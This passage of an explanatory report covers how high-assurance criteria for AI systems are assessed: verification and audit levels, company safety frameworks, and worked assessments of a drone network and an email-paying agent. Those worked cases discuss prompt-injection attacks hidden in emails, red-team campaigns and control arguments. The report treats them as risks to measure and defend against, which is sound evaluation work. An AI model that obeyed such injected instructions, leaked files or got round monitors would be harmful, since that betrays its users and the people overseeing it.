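Dalrymple and colleagues also use scales for specifications and world models. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete description of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. World models range from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 4 requires a proof that the world model follows from the laws of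 physics.

The ACAS Xu proofs show why all three scales matter. They are at level 9 for the verifier and about level 3 for the specification. They might even count as level 5 for the world model, but only because the property concerns the network's advice for a given set of inputs, which does not depend on what the world is like. The property leaves out the harder question of whether the aircraft collide, so a high score for the world model can reflect a narrow specification.

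### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, for outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | several versions of a model and some internal information | intentional concealment |
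| AAL-2, moderate | at least months | some model internals, safety documents and staff interviews | sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | several years | all models, and authority to examine any decision | deception that involves compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | completely new methods of evasion |

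The requirements for AAL-4 mention proof only for the auditors' tools. They include "formally verified open-source cryptographic provenance tooling", meaning software that keeps trustworthy records of where models and data came from. For the models themselves, the proposal relies on tests, interpretability research, monitoring and access to training data. An audit could therefore reach AAL-4 without proving anything about a model's behaviour.

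This is reasonable because the levels serve a different purpose from the scale of verifiers. AAL-4 is for parties who assume that the company, or a rival country, will cheat if it can. A perfect proof would not reassure them if the company could run a different model from the one in the proof. Records, inspections and hardware checks address that problem, and adversarial testers also attack the checking system.

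In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, though the last two would require large investments. They very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

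### A proposal to require proof

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute proposed legal requirements that would become stricter with the computing power used for training and with a model's abilities. At 10²⁶ training operations, the developer would have to show national authorities that the risk of major harm is below a permitted limit. At 10²⁷, an international agency would have to certify a formal verification that the model "provably meets required specifications". The specifications include cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and robustness to malicious use.

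Developers could perhaps prove parts of this, such as the correct operation of a switch that cuts off power. But for human values, they would need something close to a level 7 specification, which nobody knows how to write. Nobody has proved that a large language model resists every malicious prompt, either. Until that changes, the requirement would in effect ban the deployment of models above the threshold. People who think such models are too dangerous to deploy without proof might welcome that, but it should be described as a ban rather than a demanding safety test.

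At its highest level, L5, *R2AI* describes a system that can prove its safety guarantees correct under uncertainty, and cites Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. It does not specify which properties the system would have to prove or who would check the proofs, so L5 is a research goal rather than a criterion an assessor could apply.

### Ladders that end in testing or monitoring

Two other frameworks do not require proof at their highest levels. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates an AI system for a particular task from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, none of which requires proof: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Level 4 for safety and security requires the system to prevent even sophisticated misuse, as tested "through red teaming". Trusted parties must also manage all known security threats,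 and confidential information and training data must be strictly controlled.

Steinmetz and colleagues rated ChatGPT, with GPT-4, for answering questions about nuclear science. It received only level 2 for safety and security, although OpenAI had carried out red-teaming. One reason was that OpenAI had not published the detailed results, so users had to trust its judgement. The performance rating likewise depends on how well people know the system's performance rather than how good it is, so a mediocre model with a carefully measured error rate can outrank a better one that nobody has tested on the task.

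Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, published a hierarchy of evidence in September 2026, mainly for detecting bias. They use one scale for whether a system works internally as designed and another for whether it works in real use:

- Formal proofs appear at I3, the third of four internal levels. I4 combines evidence on performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty.
- The external levels run from E1, artificial tests, to E5, continuous monitoring after release.

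Separating the two scales makes sense, because a proof about a loan classifier cannot show that next year's applicants will resemble this year's. But the methods listed for I4 do not include proof, so a system could apparently reach the highest internal level without one. Maghool and Ceravolo call the hierarchy a first attempt, and some of it is unfinished. For example, they mention a level I5 that is not in their table.

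### What AI companies require of themselves

The leading companies' own frameworks set out what each company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These frameworks rely on tests and written arguments and do not require a proof about the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions that applied in 2025, required layered defences, monitoring and rapid repairs for ASL-3 models. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to obtain dangerous help consistently. For models that could automate much of Anthropic's own research, the company planned to write an argument that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. The policy's third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports about overall risk.

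OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for a report on whether a model's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm far enough. An internal group reviews the report and advises the company's leadership. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, one of the company's governance bodies must approve a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level of ability.

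These companies don't promise proofs, which makes sense because nobody can produce them. A bigger weakness is that their criteria use phrases like "very unlikely" and "far enough" without a number, and each company decides for itself whether it has met them. The safeguard levels in *R-BED* are stricter in both respects, because L2 requires thresholds the developer has fixed in advance and L3 requires an outside check.

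### Can "proof or testing" be one criterion?

Maghool and Ceravolo's I3 level includes both formal proofs and white-box testing, which comes close to accepting "formal verification or extensive adversarial testing" at the highest level. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) instead reserves the term *discharge* for proofs of mathematical obligations. Tests can support an assumption but leave it unproved.

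Testing is as conclusive as a proof when testers can try every input and the system always gives the same answer to the same input. It can be even better than a proof, because tests on the real computer include its rounding errors. A controller that reads two 16-bit sensors has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take 72 minutes to test at a million per second. With a third 16-bit sensor, the tests would take almost nine years.

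For larger systems, proof and adversarial testing usually support different claims. A developer might prove that a filter resists every small change in spelling, which a month of testing with clever rewordings could not establish, but that proof would not show whether the filter resists the rewordings.

Even for the same property, a search has to be extremely good to provide evidence as strong as a proof. If a verifier proved half of all true properties but also wrongly reported 1% of false ones as proved, it would be 50 times as likely to report a proof for a true property as for a false one. A search that found no failure would be equally strong evidence only if it had a 98% chance of finding a failure when one existed. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a team would have to find all of 149 realistic planted faults. No published red-teaming campaign for a language model comes close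 to this.

The word "or" also lets the developer choose the easier option. A developer could cite a proof of a trivial property, or the number of attacks tried by a weak red team. For a large language model, the criterion in practice means testing, because nobody can prove the properties that matter most. For a small controller, a proof may take a few seconds, so an assessor should ask why a developer chose testing instead.

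A better criterion would start with the claim to be established. It might state that no permitted sensor reading produces a forbidden command, and accept either a proof or a test of every reading. A separate criterion for a language model could state how much effort experts must spend without finding a universal jailbreak. For aircraft software, DO-333 also starts with the objective. It lets a proof replace particular tests only if the proof achieves the same objective, and it still requires tests for purposes a proof cannot serve.

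Requiring both kinds of evidence gives stronger assurance still, provided that they do not share the same weaknesses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling formal, statistical and empirical evidence without checking for common causes of failure. Suppose an assessor estimates that a proof has a 2% chance of being misleading and that tests would miss the resulting fault 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.2%. But if half of the proof's risk comes from a wrong specification, and the tests miss all of those faults because their results are judged against the same specification, the chance rises to 1.1%. Testers who work from the original safety requirement instead of the formal specification are more likely to notice the mistake.

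## How does an assessor decide that a high-assurance criterion is met?

An assessor turns the criterion into a claim that could be false, checks the evidence for it, looks for ways the claim could fail even if the evidence is sound, and records what nobody could settle. The verdict can be "met", "not met" or "undetermined". The third option is needed because evidence that nobody could check doesn't justify either of the other two.

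Suppose two developers say they meet the criterion "Safety-critical behaviour is formally verified or extensively adversarially tested." One has trained a small network that tells a delivery drone how to avoid other aircraft. The other has built a language-model agent that reads a company's email, replies to it and pays invoices. The criterion, both systems and all the figures about them are invented.

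### From criterion to claim

Nobody can assess this criterion as written. It doesn't list the safety-critical behaviours or the situations in which they matter, and it doesn't define "extensively". The assessor needs claims that each have a property, a scope and a threshold.

| System | Property | Scope | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone network | gives none of five forbidden kinds of advice, such as "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead | every approach from 200 to 2,000 metres away | no exceptions |
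| Agent: payments | pays only accounts on an approved list | any email, including an attacker's | no exceptions |
| Agent: confidential files | does not reveal them to outsiders | any email, including an attacker's | experts need more than 200 hours, on average, to cause a leak |

The list of properties should come from an analysis of what could go wrong, not from whatever the developer managed to prove.

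Thresholds are often hard to find in developers' own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. If a developer gives no threshold, the assessor should set one before seeing the results, because an assessor who has already seen them may be tempted to choose a value that the evidence meets. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria rather than only check the ones the company picked.

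### Checking a proof

The drone's developer submits proofs of four of the five properties. For the fifth, the verifier ran out of time.

The assessor starts with the specification. A colleague who has not seen the formula writes the property again from the original safety requirement, and the two versions should agree. A formula can look right but wrongly assume that the drone follows the advice with the highest score, when it follows the advice with the lowest score, as ACAS Xu does. A formula can also describe an empty set of inputs. If somebody swaps the distance limits, so that the other aircraft must be more than 2,000 metres away and less than 200, no input qualifies, and even a sound verifier will prove any property. To catch both mistakes, the assessor changes a copy of the network so that it always advises "clear of conflict", and confirms that the verifier now finds a counterexample.

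The input set also has to match the conditions in which the drone will fly. If 9,400 of 10,000 recorded encounters lie inside it, the proof doesn't cover the other 600. For those, this developer uses a runtime monitor that switches to a simple emergency manoeuvre, and the assessor has to judge that arrangement separately.

Because established verifiers have produced false proofs, the assessor asks for a certificate that a separate program can check. If there is none, a second verifier that shares no libraries with the first should repeat the proof. The proof should also leave a margin for rounding errors.

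Reading the developer's log does not replace running the proof again. The Frontier Model Forum, writing about tests of AI models, says that outsiders who follow the documented procedure may find mistakes in the original work. Rerunning a proof takes little time for a small network. An assessor with hardware similar to that used in the 2026 verification competition could repeat all of the competition's ACAS Xu questions in six hours or less.

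The assessor should give no partial credit for the unfinished proof, because the drone's fifth property might be false. Reluplex timed out on one ACAS Xu property that was later found to be false.

Finally, the assessor checks that the drone runs the network that the developer verified. To do this, the assessor compares the fingerprint of the verified network file with that of the file on the drone. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the fingerprints differ, the assessor needs a new proof.

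### Checking a test campaign

Every payment the email agent makes has to pass through a gate, a small program that blocks payments to accounts not on the approved list. The developer has proved that the gate does this, and the assessor checks the proof the same way as the drone's. As evidence that the agent does not leak confidential files, the developer relies on a two-month test campaign in which none of 50,000 attacks caused a leak.

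| Check | What the assessor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | the attacks came from 200 templates, and experts spent 400 hours on them | the hours describe the effort better than the attempts |
| Access | testers saw the agent's replies but not which filter had blocked an attack | attackers who learn how the filters work may do better |
| Independence | the developer chose and paid the testers, and approved their report | unfavourable findings may be missing |
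| Stopping rule | testing ended on a date fixed in the contract | acceptable, because the date did not depend on the results |
| Bound | no leak in 400 hours | with 95% confidence, similar testers need more than 133 hours on average |

The bound assumes that the testers would find leaks at a constant rate per hour. Even under that assumption, 133 hours falls short of the claimed 200. The developer would need 600 hours without a leak to support the claim.

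The assessor also has to check that the "no leak" verdicts are correct. Suppose the developer used a language model to judge the 50,000 replies. If the assessor reads 300 of them at random and finds no overlooked leak, the share of overlooked leaks is probably below 1%, but that could mean almost 500 leaks. Reading every transcript in which the agent opened a confidential file is a better check. If there are 900 of these, one person can read them in a few days.

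A thorough campaign can still measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking exercises, which might test skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems. For the email agent, the assessor might notice that all 200 templates put the attack in the text of an email, so the campaign did not test attacks in attachments.

Assessors can trace a claim back to its evidence, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did for a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic argued that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers at the company, so the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic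 employees. Their opinion is relevant evidence, but it comes from a small group inside the company that wants to release the model.

### Safety cases and the search for flaws

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning as a structured argument. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence or assumption behind each. For the agent's payments, it might look like this:

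- *Main claim:* no email can make the agent pay an account that is not on the approved list.
- Every payment goes through the gate. The evidence is the bank's settings and a series of failed attempts to pay without the gate.
- The gate blocks every account that is not on the list. The evidence is the proof.
- An attacker cannot add an account to the list. The developer assumes this because only two employees can edit it.

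The assessor now looks for *defeaters*, reasons why the main claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. The last line contains one. The agent can send email, so even if the gate has no bugs, an attacker could get the agent to email one of the two employees a request to add an account. The developer could fix this by requiring the employees to confirm every new account by telephone.

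Safety cases for the most capable AI models usually rely on one or more of three arguments, which Stelling and colleagues summarise. The inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it, and the alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try. Each argument has different defeaters. For example, better prompting might reveal an ability that the tests missed, which would refute an inability argument but not a good control argument.

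Safety cases have long been used in other industries, and they have serious critics. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed the year before had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them. She recommends looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

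The Frontier Model Forum lists similar faults that reviewers should look for, such as selective use of favourable data, circular arguments and underestimating what attackers can do. It also acknowledges that two reviewers may judge the same argument differently. An assessor who only reads documents will not discover a new jailbreak because, as the Forum acknowledges, documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they do.

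These criticisms are strong reasons not to accept a safety case that nobody has tried to refute, but weaker reasons to abandon the format. In the payment example, writing down the assumption about the two employees made the flaw easy to see.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an outsider can test such an argument. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked the company to complete a checklist to confirm the assumptions on which the conclusion most depended, but could not publish the answers. METR also received an uncensored draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, which was useful because internal critics often know where an argument is weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) separates Anthropic's argument from METR's judgement of it, and separately discusses whether the information was adequate and whether the analysis was rigorous.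 An assessor needs to answer both questions, since a careful analysis of incomplete information can still mislead.

### The two verdicts

For the drone, the assessor confirms the proofs of four properties and finds that the monitor works, so those properties are met. The fifth property is undetermined, which leaves the whole criterion undetermined.

Even if the developer points to the word "or", a month of adversarial testing would not be enough for the fifth property under the restated claim, which allows no exceptions. Testing cannot rule out exceptions when the inputs vary continuously. The developer should give the verifier more time, or make the monitor take over in the region where the proof is missing. Even when all five properties are settled, the assessor should record that they concern the network's advice and do not rule out a collision.

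The email agent's payment claim is met once the developer introduces the telephone check. The claim about confidential files is not met, because the evidence supports only 133 hours and the threshold is 200. The assessor also finds that the developer has updated the model since the tests, so even the 133-hour figure applies to an older version. The overall verdict is "not met". An assessor who had accepted the original wording and counted attempts could easily have passed this agent based on the 50,000 attacks.

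Either verdict applies only to the versions the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the drone, a new, longer-range sensor would be enough to require reassessment.

### How real assessments grade evidence

*AgentStripes*, published in October 2026, comes closest to this procedure. It rates 40 features of an AI agent from 0 to 3 and separately records how strong the evidence for each rating is. The agent's level, from 0 to 7 stripes, depends partly on the weakest evidence for a few safety behaviours, including stopping after a set number of steps, reporting errors and not obeying instructions hidden in web pages or emails.

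| Weakest evidence for the safety behaviours | Highest possible level |
|---|---|
| documentation or program code | 2 |
| the developer's own test runs, checked for tampering | 4 |
| a published test suite that anyone can run, or the assessor's own tests | 6 |
| tests by somebody independent of both the developer and the assessor | 7 |

A developer therefore cannot reach the upper levels by describing a safeguard well. If the assessor could not check a requirement, the result is a range of levels, with the lower end as the headline result.

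The tests are fairly small, however. For hidden instructions, the minimum is 20 attacks that the developer has not seen, each repeated five times without a failure. Passing 20 different attacks rules out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence, so an agent could have seven stripes and still obey one hidden instruction in ten. *AgentStripes* is not meant for deciding whether to deploy an agent, and the small number of tests is a good reason not to use it for that.

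In its first trial, language models judged 30 open-source agents from their code and documentation alone. No agent could receive more than two stripes because nobody had run the agents. One agent received two stripes and 17 received one. The other 12 were undetermined because the models had not seen some of the necessary files.

In their review, Stelling and colleagues grade companies' written commitments instead. Their 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. A commitment that a company "may consider" something scores lower than a firm promise. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

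A high score would still not show that a company is safe. The reviewers checked whether a commitment exists, not whether it is adequate, so a company could score well even if it set its danger threshold far too high. Companies also break their commitments; according to the review, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised to publish.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. Seven reviewers studied evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and graded the companies in the areas they knew well. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. The evidence came mostly from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute could not check companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were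 truthful.

Other assessors interview the people involved. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine interviews with a rubric for each stage of a system's development and use. They tried this procedure on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Interviews can reveal problems that tests would miss, such as a safeguard that staff routinely switch off. But Kim and colleagues do not try to show that a better process leads to better results, so a good score for the process cannot replace evidence about what the system does.

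None of these four methods could establish the claims about the drone or the email agent. They are useful for comparing systems or companies and for finding gaps, but a high-assurance criterion requires a definite answer about a particular behaviour.

### How often do assessors agree?

The best available figures come from *AgentStripes*, where each panel of judges consisted of three Claude models rather than people. When a new panel judged the same 30 agents from the same files, it gave 27 of them the same level as the first panel had. If the two panels had assigned levels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 16. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79.

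For 22 of the agents, the researchers could also compare two panels that had mostly seen different selections of files. Only 11 levels matched, about one more than expected by chance, and kappa fell to 0.09. But the panels still gave similar ratings to the features they both rated. They disagreed about levels because one panel often had not seen the file it needed to rate a crucial feature. Assessors should therefore make sure they have the same evidence before they compare verdicts.

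The judges also disagreed most about some of the features that matter most for safety. On a similar scale, agreement within a panel was 0.22 on whether an agent reports its failures and 0.37 on whether it keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions. The judges were all models from one company's family, so a more varied panel might have agreed even less.

Human assessors have published far less about how often they agree. *AgentStripes* examined other maturity and governance models for AI agents and found none that reported how often assessors agreed on its levels. Stelling and colleagues had two researchers review every score, then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores but left no record of how much the reviewers first disagreed. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential,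 so a C could mean that every reviewer chose C or that half chose A and half chose F.

The two projects can at least be compared. Five companies appear in both, and the institute's reviewers used safety-framework indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the organisation behind the 65-criterion review.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
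|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which are only a point apart in the first column. Some of the companies changed their policies between the two assessments. The assessments agree well on which companies are ahead, but this agreement is much less helpful for deciding whether a criterion is met, because 34% sounds like a failure and B− sounds like a comfortable pass.

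Rankings diverge more when assessors measure different things. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and other published work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Conflicts of interest can also affect rankings. SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework and then ranked G42 third of 12. SaferAI discloses this in its review and gives the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

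An assessor and a developer with much the same information can reach different verdicts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the two sides can plausibly disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, it is too vague for a high-assurance criterion.

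*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) warns that assessors may score its criteria inconsistently, and suggests using a Delphi study to reduce the problem. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. If assessors published the grades from both rounds, readers could see how much they disagreed and how much the discussion changed their grades.

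### What assessors may see and publish

To check a proof, an assessor needs the weights, the specification, the verifier and a way to identify the deployed file. Checking a claim based on testing usually requires more, including the raw transcripts, a description of the filters, interviews with the testers and the ability to run new attacks. Three recent arrangements could provide some of this.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusions they publish.

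METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a practical test of these terms. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

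METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but outside readers still have to trust METR's judgement, particularly since METR adds that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations.

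OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a few months' delay could mean that a report describes a model users can no longer choose.

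The third arrangement is still being worked out. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises from September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which leaves many details to be settled in each contract. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only at the end of January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what to check.

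| Arrangement | Enough to check a proof? | Enough to check a test claim? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | yes, if the access includes the weights and the deployed file | probably for METR, but readers may not see the evidence |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | only if the agreed scope includes both files | only if it includes transcripts, filters and new attacks |
| Auditors for the six companies | depends on the contract | depends on the contract |

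An assessor with access may still lack independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has granted.

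The last objection is correct, and it would be decisive if METR's job were to stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Judging whether a criterion is met requires less power, but the assessor must be willing to publish bad news. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold is some evidence that METR is willing. An assessor is more likely to withhold bad news when a company can choose among many assessors and drop the strict ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard contracts, full disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between a company and its auditor.

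Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that the assessors' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access. A second team with the same files can repeat the drone's proofs in an afternoon. Repeating the email agent's 400 hours of attacks would take ten people a working week, and a different group of experts might find a leak on the first day.
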